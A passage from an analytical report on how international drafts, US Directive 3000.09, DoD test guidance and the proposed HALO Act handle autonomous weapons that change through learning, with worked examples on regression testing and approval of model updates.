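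The chair's proposal also dropped the number of engagements from the list of limits. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the wording restored. Norway called such a limit a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with what its commander intended. The depot gun case supports Norway's argument, since a cap on shots would have stopped the gun but a list of approved target types would not have.

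| Subject | December 2025 draft | Text under discussion in the final week |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon changing its mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | No substantial change unless a human executes or authorises it |
| Number of engagements | Among the limits to set | Absent from the chair's proposal |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must" conduct them, in line with their own legal obligations |
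| Modifications to an existing weapon | Review if the impact is significant | Review if the impact is substantial |
| Human role | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Anyone applying the clause will need the exact wording from that document, because the delegates' speeches concerned an earlier proposal and the group received another revised draft on 3 September.

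Shortly before the adoption, Turkey put on record its reading of the clause, which had apparently become paragraph 36D by then. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey understood that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is the easier case of the two, because a drone that finds a new route inside its approved area has not changed any limit.

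Self-protection may involve force. Suppose a commander authorises an armed ground vehicle to fire at anything that attacks it, and the vehicle then learns to classify more kinds of approach as attacks. The authorisation stays the same, but it now puts more people at risk. Turkey's reading would cover the original permission to return fire, but it is much less clear that it should cover what the vehicle has learned since.

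### The separate clause on modifications

Under the December draft, states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This clause probably matters more for recognition software because it covers changes inside the model, even if every mission parameter stays the same.

In the final week, the adjective was again in dispute. The United Kingdom proposed replacing "substantial" with "material", arguing that legal reviewers know the term better. "Material" is also more practical because "substantial" suggests a large change, whereas lawyers generally call a fact material if it could affect a decision. An update that caused a system to mislabel only ambulances would be small but clearly material.

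Some delegations wanted to delete the clause. Ukraine, Spain and Panama wanted to keep it, and Ukraine argued that reviewing a modified weapon is a different task from reviewing a new one. Researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that the review ensure "continued" compliance, so that nobody would treat the first approval as permanent.

How much the change from "should" to "must" strengthens the text depends on the state. For a party to Additional Protocol I, "must" largely repeats Article 36, while a state outside the protocol can argue that the word adds no obligation. Turkey noted that it is not a party and declared that each state would conduct the reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

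The July 2026 draft required testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", as the ICRC noted in its comments. By the final week, the chair's suggestions no longer included the word "variable", and the Utrecht researchers warned that states could then test in too narrow a range of conditions. This is a serious weakness for learning weapons, which may behave differently when conditions in the field differ from those in training and testing (distribution shift).

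The July version also required weapons to be traceable. The British delegate explained that engineers call an AI system traceable if they can reconstruct its life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs. The Utrecht researchers suggested that states keep records such as operational logs. For a weapon that learns in use, those records would also have to include the model's parameters each time it fired.

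### A new vehicle under an old target list

Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack tanks. The enemy starts welding metal roofs over its tanks, and the drone's recogniser learns from the drone's flights to label the new shape "tank". Nobody has changed the target list, so whether the drone has modified its mission parameters depends on what "tank" means on that list.

Let L be the list of authorised labels. The drone attacks the set of objects

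A(θ) = all objects x for which the label f(x, θ) is on L

Learning changes θ, which changes A even though L stays the same. Suppose the drone's area contains 50 ordinary tanks, 10 roofed tanks and 200 tractors, some with metal cabs. Before learning, the recogniser labels 45 of the ordinary tanks, none of the roofed tanks and 2 of the tractors as tanks. After learning, it labels 45 of the ordinary tanks, 9 of the roofed tanks and 20 of the tractors as tanks. The authorised list still has one word on it, but ten times as many tractors are at risk.

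On a narrow reading, a mission parameter is whatever the commander entered, so the drone complies with the clause. This reading makes compliance easy to check, and it fits Turkey's statement. But the clause would then barely constrain recognisers, since a drone could learn to attack almost anything under the label "tank".

On a wider reading, the parameter is the kind of object the commander meant. The clause would then rule out the tractors but arguably permit the roofed tanks, which are tanks by any ordinary meaning. However, the same update produced both results, so the drone cannot keep one without the other. On this reading, the clause would also need a word like "substantially", because otherwise any update that changed a single label could breach it.

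The wider reading fits the clause's purpose better, because the December draft lists target types among the limits that help people to anticipate a weapon's effects. Under the narrow reading, the clause on modifications would still apply. The recogniser's update affects how the drone identifies targets, so the state should review it, which no lawyer can do mid-flight. The drone could therefore collect pictures of the roofed tanks but would have to wait for approval before using what it had learned to select targets.

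Other changes come out differently:

| Change during a mission | Clause on mission parameters | Clause on modifications |
|---|---|---|
| A radio learns a new hopping pattern | No limit changes | Probably no review |
| A drone extends its search area by 3 km | Needs human authorisation | Probably no review, since the weapon itself is the same |
| A drone excludes a school from its area | Needs authorisation on a literal reading, although the change protects people | Probably no review |
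| A recogniser lowers its own firing threshold | Depends on whether the commander set the threshold | Review needed |

In all these cases, the draft also prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. A drone could satisfy the clause on mission parameters and still be prohibited, for example if its recogniser changed so often that the commander could not predict what it would attack.

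### China, the United States and Russia

In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva group, China proposed the most direct test for learning weapons. The paper lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and evolves. China defines evolving as learning from its surroundings and expanding its functions beyond human expectations.

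If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, the test excludes very few weapons. A drone that learned to attack new kinds of vehicle would still be acceptable if it had a working off switch. "Human expectations" are also hard to define. The engineers may expect the drone to learn new vehicles while the commander does not, and a manufacturer could predict such a wide range of behaviour that almost nothing the drone did would exceed its expectations.

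In September 2026 China had reservations about the clause on mission parameters because its delegate feared it might imply constant human control and rule out reliable authorisation by people. China also wanted to keep target types in the list of limits but remove duration and geographical scope. This is compatible with its older criterion, which is aimed at weapons that escape human control and leaves ordinary adaptation to states.

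The United States called the clause on mission parameters problematic "from both a practical and legal perspective". It proposed measures that would let people redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, where feasible. Such measures could limit the damage after a weapon had learned something wrong, but they would not stop it from learning. They would also offer little protection if jamming cut the link, because people probably could not intervene.

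The US delegation accepted that commanders must always assess the anticipated effects of using an autonomous weapon. This could restrict learning indirectly, since nobody can soundly assess a weapon that may behave differently an hour later. But in March the delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Pakistan pointed out in September, about similar wording, that a commander can act with care and still be unable to stop a weapon.

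Russia opposes new restrictions in general. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that states should choose their own methods of human control. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce humanitarian harm in war. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Russia already has to review its new weapons, but under its approach no outside rule would determine when learning had changed a weapon enough to make it a new one.

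### What the Review Conference decided

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria had complained beforehand that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

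The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented it, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

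The clause on mission parameters therefore binds no state. Some of the text around it restates law that already applies, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and states must obey that law whatever happens to the text. The rest may influence how military lawyers think about updates. Ukraine suggested that agreement on legal reviews could help develop an international standard, but Turkey accepted the text only as a "technical reference" and denied that it created new obligations.

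A binding protocol would take even longer. Under the convention, a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only states that accept it.

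## What national rules require before a changed weapon is used

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, so its duty to check a changed weapon comes mainly from its own rules. The central one is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012. The U.S. Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023. The new version does not expressly forbid or permit learning in use. It requires officials to watch for changes, test them and, if they are large enough, approve the weapon again.

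### A retrained drone under Directive 3000.09

Suppose the US Army has a loitering drone that searches a set area for tanks and attacks them without an operator choosing each one. It uses version 14 of its recognition model. The enemy starts welding metal roofs over its tanks. Engineers retrain the model off the drone on new pictures, and version 15 is ready to load.

The drone has already passed two senior reviews under the directive. Before formal development, it needed approval from the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needed approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and again from the vice chairman. The second time, the officials had to verify that testers had assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that somebody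 was monitoring its environment, data inputs and use for changes that could cause failures.

The tests also had to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", for which the directive prescribes no method. If the drones share sightings, the analysis would presumably have to cover groups of them, since a lone drone receives no reports to react to.

Version 15 needs a legal review because the directive requires one for modifying an autonomous weapon as well as for buying it. Testers then have to confirm that the change has not degraded "critical safety features", which the directive does not define. The boundary of the search area and the abort command would surely count. It is less clear whether the ability to tell a tank from a tractor counts. If it does not, the retrained recogniser in the earlier example of roofed tanks could pass this check even though it put ten times as many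 tractors at risk. Including it fits better with the directive's stated purpose of reducing failures that lead to unintended engagements.

The tests also have to identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state then gets its own tailored tests, as directed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees testing under realistic combat conditions. Changes in how the weapon moves between states may require a fresh operational test of the whole system. The directive describes these moves with a "state transition matrix". For the drone, it might look like this, with the current state on the left and the possible next states across the top:

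| From | Search | Track | Attack | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | No | Yes |

An update that let the drone go straight from searching to attacking would change the "No" in the first row to "Yes", and the director could order a retest of the whole drone. Version 15 changes no cell in the table because the drone still tracks an object before attacking it, although it now attacks more kinds of object.

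The directive defines the matrix by the system's "ability" to move between states, which suggests a list of permitted moves. That list is the same for both versions. A matrix of probabilities would show the difference, because the drone's chance of moving from tracking a tractor to attacking rises from 1 to 10 per cent (from 2 tractors in 200 to 20).

The directive requires tests of every change, and it also requires weapons to be easy to change. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. A model that nobody could update for a year would therefore fail, however well it otherwise performed. These requirements favour adaptation, although they concern reprogramming by people, not by the weapon itself.

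How fast an army can adapt then depends heavily on how fast it can test. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every ten days, retraining takes two days and testing takes five. The army's drones would fly with an out-of-date model for seven of every ten days. Cutting retraining to one day would save a day, while automated tests that took one day would save four.

### When a change needs a new senior review

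A modified weapon has to go back to the senior officials if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved weapon, and if the difference takes it outside what the officials approved. Engineers therefore have more freedom when the first approval is broad. They could change more in a drone approved "for attacking armoured vehicles in open country" than in one approved for two named models of tank in one region.

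It is doubtful that retraining changes a weapon's "algorithms". The directive does not define the word, but the Pentagon's 2024 test manual defines it as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. Under that definition, running the same training procedure on new pictures would produce a new model without changing the algorithm. Lawyers need not apply that definition to the directive, and it would be odd if they did, because the model's parameters determine what the drone attacks. Still, a programme that wanted to avoid a new review could argue that retraining had not changed the weapon's algorithms.

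| Change to the approved drone | New senior review under the directive |
|---|---|
| Version 15 recognises roofed tanks | Probably not, if the approval covered tanks in general and expected new camouflage |
| A new version also attacks trucks | Yes, if the approval covered only tanks |
| A new version is meant for use over towns | Yes, if the approval covered only open country |
| The drone can attack without tracking first | Perhaps, depending on how the approval described its algorithms |
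| The enemy changes its paint and the drone stays the same | No, but monitoring should lead to new tests |

The senior review applies to new and modified weapons, so an enemy's new paint does not trigger it. The service that owns the drone must still monitor for changes in the environment that call for further testing. The directive also requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field of warfare, to use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. A commander who sent the unmodified drone over a town would breach that duty if the approval covered only open country.

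### Exempt weapons and the waiver

The gun at the ammunition depot would not go to the senior officials for review. The directive exempts autonomous weapons that defend a base with people on it against sudden or massed attack, provided an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Similar exemptions cover weapons that defend crewed or uncrewed vehicles. Officials have to document that a weapon qualifies for an exemption before development and again before fielding.

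These exemptions are reasonable because nobody has time to approve each shot at a salvo of rockets, and an operator can stop the weapon. However, Patriot in its automatic mode would probably be exempt, and it has one of the worst documented records of unintended engagements. Operator supervision did not save the Tornado's crew in 2003. The testing rules are what protect people from a bad update to such a weapon, since they apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review.

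Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. One example is a drone that steers itself to a vehicle the operator has chosen. If that drone learns in use to look for a similar vehicle nearby whenever it loses its lock, it is now selecting targets. But the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do, and nobody intended the drone to select targets, so it may still qualify for the exemption. Combatant commanders must make sure that forces do not use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval. This works for deliberate changes, but if the drone has moved outside the exemption through its own learning, the commander has to discover the change before acting on it.

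The directive may not cover software that supplies information to weapons, because it does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. An American network of microphones like Ukraine's Zvook could retrain its model every week without having to meet any requirement in the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would close much of the gap, but it would also subject far more updates to rules written for drones and missiles.

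In an urgent military need, any of the four officials who carry out the senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The testing section has no such exception, so an urgent update to the drone would still need tests. The directive also sets no time limit on a waiver, so a weapon that entered service in an emergency could receive updates for years without the officials ever agreeing on its approved scope. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, legislative text in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, sets notification requirements for these waivers.

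### Whether the rules catch gradual learning

Now suppose the drone learns in use and, over forty flights, reaches the same parameters as version 15. Several parts of the directive seem to cover this. The senior review compares a modified weapon with the approved one, so forty small changes count as one large one. The armed services must test "any changes to the system" after its initial operational test. And a commander can hardly use a drone consistently with its testing if it differs greatly from the version that was tested.

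Senior reviews take place before formal development and before fielding, and a drone already in service passes neither point again. After off-board retraining, whoever loads the new version can ask for the test report, but a drone that learns in use changes without anyone loading a new version, so that opportunity to ask never arises.

The directive's lists of what to monitor cover the system's design, environment, data inputs and use, but do not mention the model's parameters. Monitoring might therefore not fill the gap, because a programme could track everything listed and still miss a change in the parameters.

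On the ordinary reading of the directive, operating states are modes such as searching and attacking, and learning can change what the drone does in each mode without adding a new one. A broader reading would come close to banning learning in use. The directive's definition of an operating state covers any "vector reflecting the status of the system", and a model's parameters are a vector. If every new set of parameters were a new operating state, every learning step would need its own tailored tests, and the drone in the example would need forty rounds of them. The drafters probably did not mean this, because the transition matrix would then need a row for every set of parameters the model could reach, and nobody could write that down.

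So the directive can cover gradual learning, but only if a programme decides in advance what to measure and how much change is too much. The senior officials could require this when they first approve a weapon. For example, they could approve a radio that learns within fixed channels and power limits, and treat anything beyond those limits as a new weapon. The directive's text does not prevent such an approval, which would work much like the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices.

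### What the test manual and guidebook add

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024) deals more directly with learning. Testers must characterise emergent behaviour and failed tests as the system "learns and changes its behavior based on the input data". Test plans must explain when, how and how often engineers train the models, and identify the regression tests that follow, which repeat earlier tests on the new version to find what the change has made worse.

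The manual also gives each programme manager, the official who runs a weapon's development and purchase, three tasks that bear on change after fielding:

- write the criteria that will trigger new operational tests
- plan how to supply fresh data so that engineers can update the model as missions change
- prevent data from the field from harming the model's behaviour.

The first of these supplies what the directive lacks, but the manual leaves the number to the manager. One programme might retest when a new version labels 1 per cent of vehicles differently from the tested one, while another might wait until 10 per cent. Managers also have budgets and deadlines, which is a reason for somebody else to check the figure. The operational test director reviews the test documents for programmes under the director's oversight.

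Testers must also support the monitoring of fielded systems and enable "timely detection of data drift". The manual's examples of monitoring support include automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

According to the manual, training the same model on the same data can produce different results each time, because training involves chance. If engineers lose the file for version 15 and retrain it from the same pictures, the result is not the version that testers approved. An approval should therefore cover one exact set of parameters, not the data and method used to produce them.

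The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) or to generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The simulated radio that learned to avoid a jammer is the best candidate for bounded learning, but it used reinforcement learning, so the manual would not cover it. The directive would still apply if the radio were part of an autonomous weapon.

The other limit is that the manual's definition of emergent behaviour covers only interactions between simple components within one complex AI system. A swarm might fit if officials treat it as a single system, but two opposing armies whose software keeps launching more interceptors in response to each other would not. The directive does not define "emergent behavior", so its duty to analyse such behaviour could be broader.

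The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test systems during development. It says that systems with machine learning can keep learning and changing during operation, so testers have to allow for performance that varies over time. It also lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning, with a fuller discussion due in later editions. The Pentagon therefore expects the method to be used in weapons before it has settled how to test it.

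The guidebook's most useful advice on learning systems is that regression tests should cover the worst case as well as the average. Suppose version 14 mislabels 3 per cent of vehicles of every kind. Version 15 mislabels only 1.4 per cent of most vehicles but 60 per cent of tractors with metal cabs, which make up 1 per cent of the test pictures. Its overall error rate is

0.99 × 1.4% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 2.0%

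Version 15 is clearly better on average, but it is twenty times more likely to mistake a farmer with a metal cab for a tank crew. The guidebook explains that standard statistical test designs tend to miss such cases because they assume performance changes smoothly between tested conditions, which is often untrue of machine learning. It recommends that testers also search deliberately for failures between those conditions.

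### The HALO Act

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directives and manuals, but a bill in Congress would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee.

The bill as introduced has no section on learning in use. The closest rule requires each system to have constraints on its actions, targets, area, time and context, "which the system may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". This is stricter than the Geneva clause on mission parameters because it has no qualifier like "substantially". Like that clause, it has the odd result of restricting a drone that halves its search area to avoid refugees, since that is also a modification. The bill does not specify whether a person may authorise changes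 in advance. If so, a commander could approve a range of changes before launch, which would permit a form of bounded learning.

A second provision requires the "designated commander" to review the matter before a system attacks targets that nobody has authorised or materially expands its targets or area. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. That could be a general thousands of kilometres away who is responsible for many weapons, so reviews would be slow or the general would have to rely on someone else's judgement. An officer close to the operation would know more about the area into which the system would expand.

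Much of the rest repeats the directive with small changes of wording, several of which matter for weapons that change:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | HALO Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| New senior review | If changes differ substantially and fall outside the earlier approval | If changes differ materially |
| What monitoring may lead to | More testing | More testing or a new legal review |
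| What needs tailored tests after fielding | New or revised operating states | Those, and "other relevant changes in the system" |
| Waiver for urgent need | Yes | None |

The third row would do the most to catch gradual learning. A drone that had learned to attack more tractors would have changed in a relevant way, even if its operating states had not, and testers would have to examine it. The first row lowers the threshold for review and removes the argument about what the earlier approval covered. "Materially" is also close to the word the United Kingdom preferred in Geneva. As in the directive, however, tests after fielding depend on what the operational test director orders.

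The bill would also require records of target selection and decision logic detailed enough for people to review an engagement afterwards. The operational test director would keep a central collection of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour. This could help all the other crews learn what one crew has discovered, which would have saved many cargo drones in the depot example.

The bill has wide exceptions to its design rules and senior reviews. It exempts defences against incoming munitions if there is no time for a person to authorise each engagement and nobody could reasonably foresee death or serious injury. The same exception lists "unmanned aircraft systems", which probably means defences against drones, but read literally it exempts the drones themselves. Systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets are also exempt, so software that shows an operator possible targets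 could learn without breaching those rules. The testing section still applies to all of these systems.

However, the bill narrows the exemption from senior review for weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles. Such a weapon would need the review if its engagement zone covered a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. The depot gun's exemption would then depend on what lay within its range, unless the exception for fast defences already covered the gun.

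If Congress passed the bill, it would take effect 180 days later. The Pentagon would then have another 180 days to review every covered system in use, and would have to stop using any it could not attest were compliant. An attestation describes a weapon on one date, so it suits a frozen model better than one that learns. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring reports to Congress every six months on fielded systems that do not comply.

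The lack of a waiver is the bill's most debatable feature. Without one, a force could not skip review simply because a war had started, when the pressure to skip it is greatest. But a new enemy tactic could make the old version of a weapon useless or dangerous, as the clock error did to Patriot, and a law without exceptions could delay the replacement. A short waiver that lapsed unless the officials completed the review would deal with both problems better than the directive or the bill.

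### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year after that. There has been no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force, but anyone applying it should first check the Pentagon's directives website.

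The order gives some idea of what an update might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer or quicker senior reviews. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A weapon that learned unobserved in the field would probably not meet that definition, so an update faithful to the order would still need some rule about learning.

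The order already requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "materially modify" a military AI system without federal knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that retrains a model off-board therefore needs an official's approval before sending the new version to the army's drones, but this provision does not require the official to have seen any test results. It also does not cover a weapon that modifies itself, or soldiers who retrain a model in their own workshop.

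The order also asked for standard methods within 120 days for testing military and intelligence AI, including methods for maintaining systems after fielding. It allowed for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never be public. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the order places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The quality of a review therefore depends on officials who also want the weapon in service.

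Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. For weapons that learn, the most useful additions would fit in a few sentences. They would define "critical safety features" and "system algorithms" and explicitly mention changed parameters in both the testing and the monitoring rules.

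The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, who answers directly to top leadership. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November he revised guidance meant to reform the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. These weapons include guns like the one at the depot, which are already exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them. If the reform also shortened their testing, few checks would remain to catch a bad update.

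The largest planned change is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial capability. The command's mission includes building uncrewed weapons quickly with industry and helping forces to "operationalize adaptation". The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

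Directive 3000.09 makes the armed services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, mainly responsible for testing changed weapons. Other combatant commands have duties related to how weapons are used. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it might both buy drones and direct how forces use them. That could speed up gated learning, because the people who see a model fail would work for the same commander as the people who retrain it. But one officer would then oversee both the people asking for a quick update and the people deciding whether to test it. An updated directive would need to give the command the same testing duties as the services, and should let someone outside the command choose the retesting criteria.

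## Reviewing an update before it reaches the weapon

After retraining, version 15 of the loitering drone's recogniser is a file on an engineer's computer. US rules require tests before it reaches a drone, and sometimes a new legal or senior review, but the programme's managers set the order of the work and most of the pass marks. Reviewers can't tell whether the new version is right by reading its millions of parameters, so they have to base their decision on where it came from and how it behaves.

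| Step | What the approver needs to see | Reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what may change | The intended change, what should stay the same, and the pass marks | The engineers set the pass marks after seeing results |
| 2. Record where the data came from | Source, date, place and labeller for each batch | A batch of unknown origin, or test pictures in the training set |
| 3. Retrain | The exact file, with the data, code and settings that produced it | The tested file differs from the one for release |
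| 4. Run regression tests | Both versions' results on the same cases, on the drone's own chip | A loss larger than the agreed margin |
| 5. Test rare and protected categories | Counts for each category, and what the model called the ones it got wrong | A category below its minimum, or too few examples to judge |
| 6. Run the new version silently beside the old one | The disagreements, with a person's verdict on each | New dangerous errors, or conditions unlike the planned mission |
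| 7. Obtain approval from a named person | All of the above, and any objections from testers | The approver helped build the update or had no time to study it |
| 8. Release to a few drones | Where they will fly, for how long, and what would end the trial | Units have no quick way to report errors |
| 9. Release to all | Results from the first few | A serious fault, or too few flights to reveal one |
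| 10. Keep the old version ready | A successful switch back on a real drone | The old version no longer runs on the current hardware |

The old version comes last because it stays in reserve after the release is complete, but engineers have to install it and practise switching back to it before step 8.

### From a stated change to a fixed file

For version 15, the statement might read: "Recognise tanks with welded metal roofs, by day, in open country. No change to the firing threshold or to the labelling of trucks, tractors and ambulances." Lawyers can use it to decide whether they need to review the update, and testers can use it to spot side effects, including ones that look like improvements. If version 15 also detects far more artillery, the testers should find out why, because nobody trained it to do that.

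A data record lets engineers remove a bad batch later, for example if they learn that an enemy staged the scenes in it. It also helps them keep training and test pictures apart. They should assign whole missions, rather than single pictures, to either training or testing, because two frames of the same tank taken a second apart are nearly identical, and a model trained on one will do well on the other.

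Because training involves chance, the approval has to cover one exact file. Engineers can compute a short code, called a hash, from the file, and it changes if even one parameter changes. The approver signs the hash, and the drone rejects any file that doesn't match it.

The model may change once more after training. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes software that updates military models and must compile each one for specific hardware. Compiling converts the model into a form that a particular chip can run, often with less precise numbers. The model might then give a vehicle a score of 0.901 on the laboratory's computer but 0.899 on the drone, which matters if the firing threshold is 0.9. Testers therefore need to test the compiled file.

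Regression tests should include the original acceptance tests and every case that has caused trouble, because retraining can make a model fail on cases it used to handle correctly. After the incident at the ammunition depot, for example, pictures of cargo drones would become a permanent part of the gun's tests.

A permanent test set can overstate a model's accuracy, however, if engineers also use it to choose between candidates. Suppose they train 20 models that are all 94 per cent accurate, test each on the same 1,000 pictures and keep the best. If the models' errors are independent, the best will score about 95.4 per cent through luck alone. The final test should use pictures that the engineers have never seen, and they should get only one attempt at it.

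### An average that hides lost ambulances

Suppose the final test contains 950 military vehicles and 50 ambulances. Version 14 labels 90 per cent of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, and version 15 labels 94 per cent correctly. A reviewer who saw only those two figures would probably approve version 15.

| Category | Number | Version 14 correct | Version 15 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 950 | 855 (90%) | 912 (96%) |
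| Ambulances | 50 | 45 (90%) | 28 (56%) |
| All vehicles | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 940 (94%) |

Version 15 labels 57 more military vehicles correctly than version 14 but mislabels 17 more ambulances, for a net gain of 40 correct labels. The test includes so few ambulances that they hardly affect overall accuracy. Even if version 15 had mislabelled all 50 of them, its overall accuracy would still have been 91.2 per cent, higher than version 14's.

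The average also depends on a mix of vehicles that the testers chose. Let s be the share of ambulances among the vehicles the drone meets. Version 15's accuracy is then

0.96 × (1 − s) + 0.56 × s = 0.96 − 0.40 × s

Version 14's accuracy is 0.90 whatever the mix of traffic. Version 15 is therefore less accurate even on average once ambulances exceed 15 per cent of the traffic, as they might on the road to a field hospital.

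Fifty ambulances are enough to show that this loss is real. If the two versions were equally accurate on ambulances, a difference this large on the same 50 would arise by chance less than once in 600 tests. But 50 are far too few to show that a version is safe, because even a perfect score on them is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent.

The approver also needs to know what label version 15 gave each of the 22 ambulances it got wrong. If it labelled them all "civilian van", the drone would not attack them, and the update might be acceptable. If it labelled even a few of them "tank" with a score above the firing threshold, the approver should refuse the update, however much it improves performance on military vehicles.

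Each protected category therefore needs its own minimum score. A rule that no category may get any worse would block most good updates. With 20 independent categories and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, a harmless update would still cause at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time. Testers can set a small margin for each category in advance and retest with new pictures when a result falls outside it.

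Those pictures may not exist. Kapusta and colleagues note that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. An army can photograph its own ambulances from the air, in mud, at night and under trees, but it may have few pictures of the vans and pickups that serve as ambulances in a foreign war. If it can't get enough pictures, testers should record the result for that category as "unknown", and the approver should restrict the drone to places where such vehicles are unlikely to be.

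### How many trials a weekly release needs

Suppose the programme wants to be 95 per cent confident that a new version makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n encounters without an error is (1 − p)^n. Testers need enough encounters to bring that chance down to 5 per cent when p is 0.001:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

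Each version has to get through about 3,000 trials without a dangerous error. A programme that released a version every week and tested each one from scratch would need about 156,000 trials a year (3,000 × 52).

A plan that tolerates one error needs about 4,750 trials. Testers have to choose their plan beforehand, because a team that adds more trials every time it sees an error will pass bad versions more often than it thinks. The 3,000-trial test can also reject good versions. One that makes an error in only 1 in 10,000 encounters has a 26 per cent chance of failing.

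The trials have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second can collect 3,000 frames of one truck in 100 seconds. If a model always gives the same vehicle the same label, 3,000 pictures of 30 vehicles count as only 30 trials, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. The trials also have to be representative, with roughly as much fog, darkness and deception as the drone will meet.

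Much of the evidence for one version can carry over to the next. Version 15's error rate can't exceed version 14's plus the rate of new errors, which are errors on vehicles that version 14 gets right. The programme could aim to keep each rate below 1 in 2,000. To be 95 per cent sure of both, it needs 97.5 per cent confidence in each, which takes about 7,400 trials without an error. People would judge all 7,400 trials only once, for version 14. Each week, software would then run version 14 and the latest version on 7,400 new recorded encounters, and people would check only the disagreements. If the versions disagreed on 0.5 per cent, people would check 37 encounters a week, and the update would pass only if none was a new dangerous error. Over a year, people would judge about 9,300 encounters, including the original 7,400, instead of 156,000.

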